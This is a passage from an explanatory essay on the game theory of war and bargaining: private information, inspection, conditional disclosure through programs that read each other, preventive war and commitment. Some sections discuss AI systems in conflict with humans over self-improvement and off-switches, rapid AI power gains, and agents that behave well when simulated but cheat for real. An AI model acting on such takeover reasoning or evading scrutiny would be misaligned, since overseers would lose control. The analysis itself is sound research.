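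A and B could use the same idea to avoid a war. Suppose they agree to give the whole prize to the winner of a simulated battle, which both think has the same odds as the real war. A expects 0.8 from the simulated battle, compared with 0.64 from war, and B expects 0.6, compared with 0.48. Both therefore prefer the bet to fighting, although no fixed split would have satisfied them both.

The loser of the simulation gets nothing and could still fight. If A loses but thinks it was unlucky, it still values war at about 0.64. This problem does not arise in Critch and Russell's example, because a robot divides the cake under the policy that Alice and Bob chose beforehand. A bet can overcome a difference in beliefs only if the agents can bind themselves to honor it.

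### When learning more brings war nearer

In the examples with private information about strength, B always prefers to make a concession once it knows what A will accept. Most formal work on information and war starts from models in which fully informed states never fight. Powell thinks this work overlooks pairs of opponents that would fight even if they knew everything about each other. Each new piece of information can bring such a pair closer to war.

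For example, suppose A has a 40 percent chance of winning and B knows it. War is worth 0.32 to A and 0.48 to B. B can concede 0.32, but doesn't know whether A will be satisfied. If A is satisfied, B keeps 0.68. If A is expansionist, it will use its gains to take more later, leaving B with 0.3. If B thinks A is expansionist with probability u, conceding is worth 0.68 − 0.38u to B, which is more than the 0.48 it expects from war as long as u is below about 0.53.

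At u = 0.4, an uninformed B concedes and there is no war. If B can read A's plans, it concedes to a satisfied A but fights an expansionist one, so the chance of war rises from zero to 40 percent. At u = 0.6, an uninformed B fights every A, while an informed B fights only an expansionist one, so inspection lowers the chance of war from 100 to 60 percent. B gains from inspection in both cases, even though it makes war more likely in the first. Both sides would still prefer a lasting compromise to war, but an expansionist A cannot credibly promise to stop expanding once its gains have made it stronger.

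Powell interprets Britain's policy toward Germany in the 1930s this way. Soon after Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, was prepared to believe that this might be only the first step in an expansion eastward, but warned against rushing to conclusions. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions, hoping to find one that would satisfy Hitler. Britain's view of him hardened after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939. If Powell is right, Britain would probably have stopped conceding sooner had it been able to read Hitler's plans in 1938.

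Germany may instead have misjudged Britain. Britain had backed down over Czechoslovakia, so Hitler had reason to doubt that it would fight for Poland. If this doubt caused the war, Germany might have held back if it could have read Britain's intentions. Powell accepts that this explanation can fit the events of summer and fall 1939 and the months of little fighting that followed. But he finds it much harder to explain this way why Germany launched an all-out air offensive and planned an invasion in the summer of 1940, when Britain had already been at war with it for most of a year.

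## What if being read exposes a weakness?

So far, a strong A has lost nothing by letting B see its strength. But whatever shows B how strong A is may also show B where to attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, add such a weakness to Slantchev and Tarar's model. In their example, a country can prove its military strength only by admitting inspectors, who will also learn where it is vulnerable.

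### Why a strong side may stay silent

In the earlier example, B makes a single offer to A, and war is worth 0.64 to a strong A and 0.32 to a weak one. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 percent chance that A is strong. A also has a weak point in one of two places, which B considers equally likely. B can make a sneak attack on either place, whether or not there is a war. If B attacks the right place, B gains 0.04 and A loses 0.06. If B attacks the wrong place, B loses 0.05, so it will not attack if it has to guess.

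If A stays silent, B offers 0.32. That offer is worth 0.68 − 0.52 × 0.2 = 0.576 to B, compared with 0.36 from an offer both types would accept. If A is strong, it refuses and expects 0.64 from the war.

If a strong A admits the inspectors instead, B offers exactly 0.64, because it knows A will accept. A has gained nothing by proving its strength, and B now knows where to attack, which leaves A with 0.58. Refusing the offer would not help, since B can attack the weak point during a war too. A strong A therefore keeps the inspectors out, and war follows whenever A is strong, even though A could have proved its strength at any time.

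B also loses from A's silence. War with a strong A gives B only 0.16, while a settlement would give it 0.36 even without the sneak attack. B would gladly promise to leave the weak point alone, but once it knows the location, it gains 0.04 by breaking the promise, so A has no reason to believe B. This commitment problem keeps A silent, so the information problem, B's ignorance of A's strength, persists.

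This result depends partly on B making the only offer. If a strong A could bargain for more than 0.70 after proving its strength, disclosure would be worthwhile despite the sneak attack.

Without the weak point, A would usually be unable to keep its strength secret. A strong A would lose nothing by proving its strength, and would gain if B gave it even slightly more than 0.64. B could then conclude that any A that refused inspection was weak. Economists call this unraveling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that, under a range of conditions, players who can prove their private information act as if they had disclosed all of it.

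*Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, the earlier workshop version of the paper, points out that unraveling would also work if A could prove its strength while hiding the location of its weak point. An AI system might not be able to do this. If it has to hand over all the parameters of a neural network with no cleanly separated parts, the reader gets the information about its weak point along with the proof of its strength.

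Sometimes even partial disclosure isn't enough to prevent a fight. The workshop version describes a village whose warriors camp on a mountain and are tougher the higher they camp, so evidence of their strength is also evidence of where they are. In the equilibrium it describes, only the strongest forces disclose anything, and some avoidable fights still happen.

### Inspection and security in arms control

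Governments face a similar problem when they negotiate limits on weapons. Arms races are puzzling for the same reason as wars, and a common explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) reply that a state can remove this fear by giving inspectors enough access. But the inspectors may then learn much more than whether the state is arming.

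In their model, a deal has to meet two requirements. Inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating that the inspected side prefers to comply. They must also learn little enough about everything else that the inspecting side prefers the deal to attacking or starting an arms race. The first requirement sets a minimum level of access and the second sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible.

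If inspectors could learn only whether a state was arming, some level of access would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With complete access, the inspecting side would notice any cheating at once and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal. It would therefore risk nothing by agreeing, and both sides would save the cost of arming in the meantime. Coe and Vaynman conclude that secrecy about arming can cause war only if the inspecting side cannot commit not to exploit what it learns. The same commitment problem arises in the weak-point example.

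Coe and Vaynman's first case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. By 1996, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Iraq still obstructed inspectors. They argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself from the United States, which was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the office responsible for hiding the weapons programs also ran Saddam's personal security.

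Senior American officials took Iraq's resistance to inspections as evidence that it had weapons to hide. This inference drives unraveling, but it is unreliable when inspection could harm a state in other ways. Coe and Vaynman think the 2003 war would not have happened if Iraq could have safely accepted full inspections. Their conclusion depends on their view that the United States wanted to remove Saddam largely because of the weapons programs.

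Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Warships took years to build and were hard to hide, so spies could check compliance without inspections. Limits on land and air forces would have required inspectors, and Britain resisted inspection partly because some of its war stocks were dangerously low. It feared that if the French saw what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", they would stop trusting Britain's promise to protect them against Germany. Britain was hiding general weakness, as a weak A would, as well as particular vulnerabilities.

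The United States and the Soviet Union found a partial solution in the 1987 treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere, at any time, but policymakers later decided that the United States could not safely accept such inspections itself. The two sides settled on more limited inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

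### Disclosing only to those who will not exploit it

When a state cannot reveal its strength without revealing its secrets in this way, it could still disclose both to a rival that is bound not to misuse them, which is called conditional disclosure. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each player submits a commitment that determines what it will do and to whom it will disclose its private information. Both can depend on the other players' commitments. Players can withhold information, but whatever they disclose must be true.

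In the example, A could commit to admitting the inspectors only if B commits to giving 0.68 to a strong A and 0.33 to a weak one, and to never attacking the weak point. If B commits to anything else, A discloses nothing and fights. If A's commitment differs from the agreed one, B offers nothing, which also leads to war.

| | Strong A's payoff | Weak A's payoff | B's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
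| A never discloses | 0.64, after a war | 0.32 | 0.576 |
| A discloses conditionally and B accepts the terms | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| A discloses conditionally and B refuses the terms | 0.64, after a war | 0.32, after a war | 0.416 |

Neither player can gain by changing its commitment alone, and both do better than they did when A never disclosed.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general theorem about such commitments. An outcome can be an equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

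- It is feasible in the same sense as in Kalai and colleagues' theorem, except that the moves can also depend on everyone's private information.
- Every type of every player expects at least as much from it as that type could get while the other players were punishing it. Economists call this condition interim individual rationality, because each player knows its own type but not yet the others'.

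Every equilibrium also meets these two conditions. The theorem assumes that the players start with the same beliefs about how likely each type is.

The second condition explains why disclosure has to be conditional. The punishing players can share their information with one another, but they must keep it from the player they are punishing, which might use it to protect itself. In a related design by Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes, commitments disclose information to everyone. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that this leaves the punishers open to exploitation and so supports fewer outcomes.

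Their theorem extends one from *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013), which studied players who can make conditional commitments but cannot verify each other's private information. Outcomes must then meet a third condition, incentive compatibility, which means no type would gain by claiming to be another. The deal in the table fails this condition because a weak A would claim to be strong and get 0.68 instead of 0.33.

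No deal without verification could rule out war in this example. Both types of A would have to get the same share, since otherwise the type offered less would imitate the other. A strong A can get 0.64 by fighting, so B would have to give both types that much and keep 0.36. B would refuse, because it can expect 0.416 from fighting A whichever type it is.

Verification can also reduce waste when nobody has a weak point to hide. The workshop version of DiGiovanni and Clifton's paper gives the example of two firms that bid for a prize and must both pay their bids, much as both sides in a war suffer losses from the fighting. Each firm knows only what the prize is worth to itself, which is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses this value, and a firm that values the prize at 0.8 bids 0.32 and gains 0.32 on average. With conditional disclosure, the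 firm that values the prize less can bid nothing while the other bids almost nothing. The average gain for a firm that values the prize at 0.8 then doubles to nearly 0.64. Without verification this would fail, because each firm would exaggerate how much it valued the prize.

Like Kalai and colleagues' theorem, this one shows that a peaceful equilibrium exists, but not that the agents will choose it. In the weak-point example, the original outcome is still an equilibrium, because B gains nothing by promising to spare the weak point if A commits never to disclose it, and A does best to stay silent if B makes no such promise.

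Being able to prove things can make an agent worse off. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies a party that can disclose evidence to someone who would use it to give that party only the minimum it would accept. In some equilibria, the party does worse than if it had no evidence to disclose.

### A program that checks before it discloses

The commitments in the proof cooperate only with the exact commitments they expect, so they are as fragile as Tennenholtz's exact-copy program. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore adapted Oesterheld's program, which runs its opponent and copies the result. In their version, cooperating means disclosing private information and playing one's part in the agreed outcome. In outline, the program chooses its move as follows:

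1. It runs the other programs to see whether they would disclose their information. If any of them would not, it punishes.
2. If they all would, then with a small probability ε it plays its part without checking anything else.
3. Otherwise, it runs the other programs again to see what moves they would make. If they would all play their parts, it plays its own. If not, it punishes.

A second routine decides whether to disclose. With probability ε, it discloses to everyone unconditionally. Otherwise, it discloses to another player only if that player would disclose in return and either play its part or help punish a cheater.

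As in Oesterheld's program, the unconditional steps keep the simulations from going on forever. All the programs at the same depth of simulation share a random draw, so they take the unconditional step together. The process is certain to end once this happens at two successive depths. No program has access to its depth, because a program that could detect a simulation might behave well there and cheat in the real game.

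The unconditional steps can let a player gain a little by cheating. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that switching to another program raises a player's expected payoff by at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where u is the highest payoff any player can get in the game. When ε is 0.01, this limit is about 2 percent of u. The programs therefore form only an approximate equilibrium, which gets closer to an exact one as ε shrinks.

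A smaller ε also makes the programs slower. When ε is 1 percent, it takes about 10,000 levels of simulation on average to get two unconditional draws in a row. At 0.1 percent, the possible gain from cheating falls to 0.2 percent of u, but the average number of levels rises to about a million. The number of program calls can grow exponentially with depth, so a practical version would need to store and reuse results.

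Cooper and colleagues point out that this design makes stronger assumptions than their own simulation-based programs do. It requires a shared device to coordinate when the programs stop, and each program must be able to read the exact probabilities with which another randomizes. The simulation-based programs observe only a single resulting move.

### When the code contains the secret

B has to read A's program to know what A has committed to. But if the program includes the location of the weak point, B learns it before committing to anything itself. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest several ways to avoid this.

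One remedy is to separate strategy from private data. A could show B the code that chooses its moves and hide the file that gives the location of its weak point. B would need some assurance that the hidden file contained no instructions. This separation is much harder for a neural network, whose strategy and knowledge may be mixed in the same parameters.

Another option is to use sealed copies. A and B each put a copy of themselves in the same secure box, where the copies can read each other completely but cannot act on the outside world. The copies report back only what the two commitments allow. If a copy tries to send out anything the other side's commitment withholds, the box deletes its contents. In the example, the box would only need to release B's offer. B would learn from an offer of 0.68 that A was strong, but not where to attack, so A would not have to rely on B's promise to spare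 the weak point.

Cryptography might reduce how much the parties must trust the box. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without revealing it to one another. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention this technique as a possible aid but do not work out a design.

*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a version of the sealed box for selling inventions. An inventor has to describe an idea to sell it, but a buyer who has heard the description can use the idea without paying. In the model, AI agents for the two sides negotiate inside a trusted execution environment, which is hardware built to keep outsiders from reading or altering what runs on it. If the agents agree, the system releases the invention and the payment together; otherwise, it deletes the session. When the hardware is secure enough and the agents faithfully serve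 the two sides, the only equilibrium is for the inventor to disclose everything and the buyer to pay.

The protection has a limit, because the companies that provide the hardware might steal a valuable enough secret. Stephenson and colleagues propose splitting the secret so that k providers would have to collude to read it. Suppose each provider's breach is noticed with probability p, and each colluder pays a penalty C if any breach is noticed. Collusion is then unprofitable for secrets worth up to kC(1 − (1 − p)^k)/(1 − p)^k. With three providers and a 50 percent chance of noticing each breach, the limit is 21C. An inventor with a more valuable secret would disclose only part of it.

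This limit matters more in war than in business. A military secret might be worth as much as everything the two sides are fighting over, and the penalty deters providers only if someone can impose it. Two rivals with no authority above them may have no one they both trust to do that.

An AI agent must also be able to tell whether it is in a secure environment. Bottazzi and Park explain in *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) that agents built on large language models have no built-in way to do this and can rely only on evidence in their input. An agent that mistook an ordinary server for a sealed box could give its secret away. If it made the opposite mistake, it would stay silent, and the two sides could end up in the war that disclosure would have prevented.

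DiGiovanni and Clifton expect a related difficulty between AI systems from different developers. A neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, and another system might not be able to recognize them unless the developers had coordinated in advance. If A cannot confirm that B is bound not to exploit A's weak point, A's own commitment will not let it disclose that weak point, even if B is bound.

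## Why can a coming shift in power cause war even with full knowledge?

Suppose A and B can safely disclose everything, so each knows the other's strength, plans and preferences. They may still fight if one is about to become stronger, because both know it will then demand better terms, whatever it promises now.

### When the declining side does better to fight now

In the earlier examples, A and B divided a prize once. In Powell's model, they divide a new prize, such as a year's income from a territory, in every period. Neither can bind itself to a future division. Either can start a war, and the winner takes every prize from then on, but the war makes each of those prizes smaller.

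Let each prize be worth 1, and let war destroy 20 percent of it. Both sides value a prize in the next period at 0.95 of a prize now. This number is the discount factor, written δ, and it makes all the prizes together worth 1/(1 − δ) = 20. A has a 0.4 chance of winning a war now and will have a 0.7 chance from the next period onward. B compares fighting now with waiting:

1. If B fights now, it wins with probability 0.6 and expects 0.6 × 0.8 × 20 = 9.6.
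2. If B waits, the most A can give it in this period is the whole prize, worth 1.
3. From the next period, A can get 0.7 × 0.8 × 20 = 11.2 by fighting, so it will not accept less. This leaves at most 8.8 for B, which is worth 0.95 × 8.8 = 8.36 today.
4. Waiting is therefore worth at most 9.36 to B. This is less than 9.6, so B fights.

The war gives A 6.4. If A could promise B a total of 11, A would keep 9 and both would be better off. But A would have reason to break this promise once its chance of winning reached 0.7, and B knows it. When a declining side starts a war for this reason, political scientists call it a preventive war.

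The general condition follows from the same steps. Let V be the value of all the prizes, let W_A and W_B be what each side can get by fighting now, and let W_A′ be what A can get by fighting in the next period. B fights if

W_B > 1 + δ(V − W_A′).

Since 1 + δV equals V, rearranging gives

δW_A′ − W_A > V − (W_A + W_B).

The left side is the shift in power over one period. The right side is the surplus that peace would save from destruction. In the example, the shift is 0.95 × 11.2 − 6.4 = 4.24 and the surplus is 20 − 16 = 4. War follows because the shift is larger, but the gap is only 0.24, so small changes are enough to reverse the result.

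| Change to the example | B's payoff from fighting now | B's highest payoff from waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 9.6 | 9.36 |
| A's chance rises only to 0.6 | 9.6 | 10.88 |
| The discount factor is 0.9 | 4.8 | 4.96 |
| War destroys 30 percent | 8.4 | 10.69 |
| The rise to 0.7 takes three periods, with 0.1 in each | 9.6 | 10.40 |

B can do better by waiting in every row except the first. The speed of A's rise matters. In the last row, the rise takes three periods, so A can let B have three whole prizes before becoming strong enough to take back its concessions.

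Patience makes war more likely here, because a patient B cares more about the years when it will be weak. When the agents are extremely patient, B fights if A's chance of winning will rise by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share that war destroys. If war destroys 20 percent, the threshold is 25 percentage points. An AI system that expected to run indefinitely might discount the future very little, which would put it close to this limit.

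War is unavoidable when the condition holds, but it can also happen in other cases. The payoffs from waiting assume that B makes the offers and so keeps the whole gain from avoiding war. If A made the offers once it was strong, it would give B only what B could get by fighting. In the second row, waiting would then be worth at most 1 + 0.95 × 6.4 = 7.08 to B, so B would fight instead.

### Evidence from the laboratory

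Historians can rarely tell whether a war came from a power shift or from private information, since most crises involve both. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, separated the two causes in laboratory experiments. The commitment problem made conflict much more frequent. When power was going to shift, private information made no significant difference to how often conflict occurred. Quek also found that Japan's decisions on the eve of the Pacific War fit the experimental results.

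These experiments are some evidence that removing secrets would do little to prevent wars caused by power shifts. They don't show that secrets are harmless when power is stable, and they tested people rather than AI systems.

In a later study, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that high fighting costs almost eliminated such wars if the rising side's first offer was large enough. Powell's model may explain why both matter. High costs give the two sides more to gain from peace, and an early concession is the only kind that the rising side cannot take back later.

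### What inspection can change

If A and B already agree on all the numbers in the example, reading A's program gives B no information that would prevent the war. The program may show that A will demand more once it is strong, but B already expected that.

Inspection can help when B overestimates how fast A is growing. If A's chance of winning will rise only to 0.6, but B fears it will reach 0.7, B might start a war that seeing A's plans would have prevented. But if B expected 0.6 and finds that the true figure is 0.7, inspection leads to war, as it could with an expansionist A.

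Inspection has a larger effect when A can choose whether to become stronger. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investments, not from economic growth that would have happened anyway. In their model, peace prevails if the rival can see the decision to invest. Suppose A's chance of winning will stay at 0.4 unless A builds a new weapon. If B sees A start to build it, B attacks, and A gets 6.4 minus what it has spent on the weapon. A can get at least 6.4 by not building it, so it has no reason to start.

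If A can build in secret, it may hope to finish a weapon before B finds out. B knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that A is building anything. Transparency would prevent both the secret buildup and the mistaken attack, even though A's promises would be no more believable than before. Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which Goldstein gives as an example of a preventive strike, targeted an investment of this kind.

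This works only while B's threat to attack is credible and inspection detects the investment early enough. It also doesn't help with growth that A didn't choose. Some scholars think Germany went to war in 1914 because it feared Russia's growing power, much of which came from the country's size and economic development.

### How quickly might AI systems gain power?

Goldstein argues that power shifts are especially likely in a conflict between AI systems and humanity, and gives three reasons:

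- **Scaling.** Language models improve predictably as developers train them with more data and computing power, and developers have a financial incentive to keep adding both.
- **Sudden new abilities.** Researchers found in 2022 that models trained with more computing power could abruptly become able to do tasks at which smaller models had failed completely.
- **Self-improvement.** If AI systems help to improve AI systems, each advance can make the next one come sooner.

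Speed also adds to the danger in ways that Powell's model leaves out. Goldstein cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that leaders treat a fast shift as a sign that their rival will eventually move far ahead. A fast shift also leaves them less time to arm, find allies or reach an accommodation.

Goldstein's evidence covers only performance on tests up to 2024. He notes that there is no obvious way to convert a percentage of correct answers into a percentage chance of winning a war. So his argument gives good reason to expect AI systems to become more capable, but it doesn't show whether the resulting shift in power would exceed the surplus from peace.

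The problem also arises between AI systems and humans. Humans improve slowly, so almost any progress in AI shifts the balance of power. Two AI systems might improve at the same pace, and then neither would gain on the other, however fast they advanced. The danger comes when one pulls ahead, for example because its developer finds a better training method or self-improvement turns a small lead into a large one.

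Mutual transparency could narrow such a lead, because an agent that reads its rival's code might be able to copy the improvement. The leader would then have a good reason to refuse inspection. Copying also wouldn't help a rival that lacked the hardware to run the improvement.

Goldstein proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities and ruling out self-improvement. Between two AI systems, this would work only if each could trust the other to keep to these limits.

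### Prizes that make their owner stronger

Sometimes a settlement itself causes the power shift. If A and B are dividing a strategic mountain range, whoever gets more of it will find the next war easier to win. Powell's examples include Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the 1967 Six-Day War. Dividing computing capacity would have the same effect between AI systems, since an agent with more of it could run more copies of itself or train a better successor.

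In a 1996 paper, Fearon showed that if A's chance of winning a war rises smoothly with its share, B need not refuse small concessions, even though each one makes A stronger and leads to another demand. A can ask each time for just enough to leave B indifferent between conceding and fighting. B never gains by fighting, and A gets everything saved by avoiding war, so there is no war. B may still end up with much less than it had at the start.

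The result changes if a single concession would make A suddenly stronger. Suppose A and B each have half of the computing capacity and an even chance of winning a war, and A could train a far more powerful system if it had 60 percent. B might then give up capacity until A was just short of 60 percent, but fight rather than give up the small amount that would let A reach it.

The size of the jump needed to cause war depends on which side makes the offers. Powell finds that if the dissatisfied side makes them, a jump of any size can cause war between sufficiently patient states. Once that side has the concession, it can offer its rival no more than the rival would get by fighting, so the rival gets none of what peace saves to offset its weaker position. If the other side makes the offers, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d), or 25 percentage points when war destroys 20 percent. Powell considers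 jumps this large less plausible for territory. They may be easier to imagine for AI systems if Goldstein is right about sudden new abilities.

Goldstein expects two disputes of this kind between AI systems and humans, over whether an AI system may improve itself and whether humans can switch it off. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because permission to improve a little is also permission to become a little more powerful. But Fearon's result suggests that small steps need not lead to war if their effects are also small. War is harder to avoid when a little self-improvement might lead to a great deal more, or when the dispute is over an off-switch, which either works or doesn't.

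### The advantage of striking first

A power shift can also happen in an instant. Suppose A wins 75 percent of the time if it attacks first and 25 percent if B does, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.2 of a prize worth 1 by fighting. Attacking first is then worth 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55 to either side. Each side needs at least 0.55 to accept peace, but there is only 1 to divide, so under any division at least one side gains by attacking by surprise. A war started to avoid being struck first is called a pre-emptive war.

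The two sides would still be better off at peace. An attack by A leaves A with 0.55 and B with 0.05, so together they lose 0.4. If each is equally likely to strike first, war is worth 0.3 to each on average, compared with 0.5 from an even split. But neither can trust the other to keep to that split.

The two sides could find a safe division if the advantage of striking first were smaller. If the first attacker won 65 percent of the time, attacking would be worth 0.45, and any split that gave each side at least that much would be safe. In general, a safe division exists as long as the gap between A's chance of winning when it strikes first and its chance when B does is no larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. In the first example, the gap is 0.5 and the combined losses are 0.4, so no division is safe.

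Powell shows that this is the same problem as preventive war. If A negotiates instead of attacking, B can attack, and A's chance of winning falls from 75 to 25 percent. B faces the same drop if it holds back.

Inspection could make surprise less valuable by giving the target time to prepare, but this would be harder if AI systems could plan and launch an attack within seconds. Inspection might even make a first strike more effective by exposing the target's weak points.

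### How do such wars end?

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this account explains why wars start but not why they stop. If A and B fight because neither can trust the other's promises, a few battles don't obviously make those promises more believable. A war that destroyed one side would solve the problem, but 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without total military victory. And if two sides can make peace while the commitment problem remains, it is hard to see how that problem caused the war.

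To answer this, they model war as a series of battles. Before each battle, the two sides can agree on how to divide everything they have. Each side then chooses whether to fight, and a side has an advantage if it attacks while the other holds back. Each battle uses up resources and may cause one side to collapse.

In this model, a large and rapid power shift isn't enough to cause war. A can deter a surprise attack if it can credibly threaten to fight long enough to make the attack unprofitable. But both sides want peace, so once B has attacked, A would rather settle quickly than carry out a long, destructive retaliation. B therefore has less to fear from attacking. As the fighting destroys resources, there is less to gain from continuing the war, and the threats that support peace become credible. By then, both sides may be worse off than if they had given up the whole prize at the start.

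The model implies that an agent that can bind itself to a long retaliation might never have to carry it out. In this case, knowing the other side's preferences perfectly is part of the problem, because B can see how much A would want to settle.

### Shifts of power within one side

The agent that decides whether to fight may also fear losing power at home. Powell models side A as two factions. The one in power decides whether to fight and must give the other at least a minimum share of whatever A has. Winning a war improves the ruling faction's chance of staying in power.

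Suppose A has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 percent of the prize. Whichever of A's two factions holds power afterward gets 90 percent of A's share, and the other gets 10 percent. The ruling faction has a 40 percent chance of keeping power if A settles and 90 percent if A fights and wins. A settlement that gives A share x is worth (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1)x = 0.42x to the ruling faction. War is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.328. The ruling faction will therefore settle only if A gets at least 78 percent of the prize. B can get 40 percent by fighting, so it will concede no more than 60 percent, and war follows.

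If A were a single agent, it would accept any share above 40 percent. The rival faction could also prevent the war by promising to share more generously if it took power, but nobody could hold it to that promise. An AI system that negotiates for a government or company could have the same problem, because its instructions come from whoever is in charge. B could read every line of the system's code and confirm that it was following its instructions faithfully, but this would not resolve the struggle among the people giving them.

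### When peace costs more than war

In all these examples, keeping the peace costs nothing. Real rivals have to keep spending on deterrence, and Powell shows that this spending can cause war even when power isn't shifting.

Suppose A and B each have an income of 0.5 per period and must each spend 0.15 on arms to deter an attack. Peace leaves each of them 0.35. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking everything. War destroys 20 percent of their combined income, but the winner no longer needs to arm, so each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 in every later period. If they are patient enough, both prefer war, because together they spend 0.3 per period on arms, more than the 0.2 that war would destroy. Any advantage from building up forces and then attacking makes war even more attractive.

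President Eisenhower considered a similar problem in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. In a letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, he accepted that the United States could deter a Soviet attack by being ready to inflict greater losses. But he worried that paying for that readiness indefinitely would "either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. He thought the government might then have to consider starting a war at the moment that suited it best.

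Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, calls this situation costly peace and identifies two sources of it besides arming. Outsiders may impose sanctions or withhold rewards while a dispute lasts, or one side may keep taking the other's wealth, which discourages the victim from producing it. Coe uses arming to explain the 2003 Iraq War, sanctions to explain the civil conflicts in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, and the taking of wealth to explain the American War of Independence.

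A war of this kind can leave both sides better off than the armed peace they would otherwise have had, so Coe concludes that preventing it might not always be a good thing. In the example, however, A and B would each have 0.5 if neither had to arm, which is better than the 0.4 they expect from war. Coe attributes their failure to reach an unarmed peace to the same private information and commitment problems that cause other wars.

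The amount inspection could save therefore depends on why the two sides are armed. If each spends 0.15 because it can't see what the other is building, inspection might let both cut spending to 0.05. Peace would then be worth 0.45 to each, and neither would want to fight. This fits Coe's later work with Vaynman on inspections and the Iraq War.

But with few arms on either side, a small buildup could be decisive, so inspectors would have to notice it before it was finished. And if B would attack a weakly armed A even when each could see everything the other had, A would still need to spend the full 0.15 on defense, though inspection would let it know exactly how much it needed.

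## Can an agent that can be read also bind itself?

In the preventive war example, B attacks because A's chance of winning is about to rise from 40 to 70 percent. War is worth 9.6 to B and 6.4 to A, so both would prefer a treaty worth a total of 11 to B and 9 to A. Suppose A promises to keep such a treaty and lets B read its code.

B might only learn from A's code that A will break the treaty once it is strong. The code might instead contain a commitment to keep the treaty as long as B does not attack. This is better for B, but the commitment is only in the program A is running today. If B gets the whole first prize, A's share under the treaty is worth about 9.5 from the second period onward, but by then A could get 11.2 by fighting. A, or the company or government that owns it, would gain at least 1.7 by deleting the commitment. A could also leave its own code alone and train a successor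 without the commitment.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call a change of this kind a type shift. They ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if it were about to develop AI powerful enough to threaten their survival. The rivals may trust today's leaders, but those leaders may change their minds or leave office. In their model, B should refrain from attacking only if the chance of such a change is at most c/V. Here c is what B loses by attacking a rival that would have kept its word, and V is what B loses by trusting one that breaks it.

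In the example, c is 11 − 9.6 = 1.4. If A breaks the treaty and leaves B only the 4.8 that B could then get by fighting, B ends up with 1 + 0.95 × 4.8 = 5.56, so V is 11 − 5.56 = 5.44. B should trust A if the chance of a broken treaty is below about 26 percent. A therefore doesn't need to make its promise unbreakable, and several imperfect safeguards together might be enough.

### Code that nobody can change

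Program games assume that the program each player submits is the one that runs. Outside the model, something has to prevent players from running a different program.

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, trained agents that could bind themselves without reading each other's code. In each round, every agent proposes its own next action, sees the other proposals, and decides whether to commit. If all of them commit, they carry out the proposals. If any agent declines, they all choose freely. This makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and in several harder games the agents earned more than agents trained by other methods. Zhu and colleagues avoided transparency partly because they thought revealing source code might be impractical. But their agents could bind themselves without reading each other only because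 the simulated environment enforced every commitment.

Rivals in the real world would have to build the enforcer themselves. One proposal would build limits into the chips that run AI systems, but its designers think the technology could take several years to develop. Software alone offers little protection, because anyone who has a model's parameters can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. Patell and Guest point out two gaps that would remain even if B could check that the code it saw is the code that is running. A might have other systems that B does not know about, and a system that would never attack B might still invent a weapon that A's owner could use without the system's help.

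Locking the code is also risky, because developers could no longer correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong. A device that makes promises credible can make threats credible too, and Clifton warns that this could increase the total losses from conflict.

### A successor built by both sides

A and B could instead build a new system together and give it the goal of carrying out their treaty. Clifton calls this a "value handshake". B would no longer need to worry about what A might want later, because A would no longer be making the decisions.

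For this to work, A and B would have to hand over enough weapons and computing capacity that neither could defeat the successor. If A kept its growing forces, it could overthrow the successor once it was strong enough. The successor would also have to keep to the treaty when it built its own successors. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to help build the next one unless the next one carried the same guarantee. They expect this to be extremely difficult because developers cannot yet reliably control the behavior of even one generation.

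Clifton gives three reasons why AI systems might fail to use such methods:

- Designing a transparent successor may take so much time and effort that whoever attempts it falls dangerously behind.
- AI systems may be able to start a destructive war before they are able to design such a successor.
- Some systems may be so complex that the only way to learn how they would act is to run expensive simulations of them.

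Delay is especially harmful during a power shift. In the example, A becomes strong after one period. If the successor took two periods to build, A could abandon the project halfway through, after B had lost its best chance to fight.

### Hostages and enforcers

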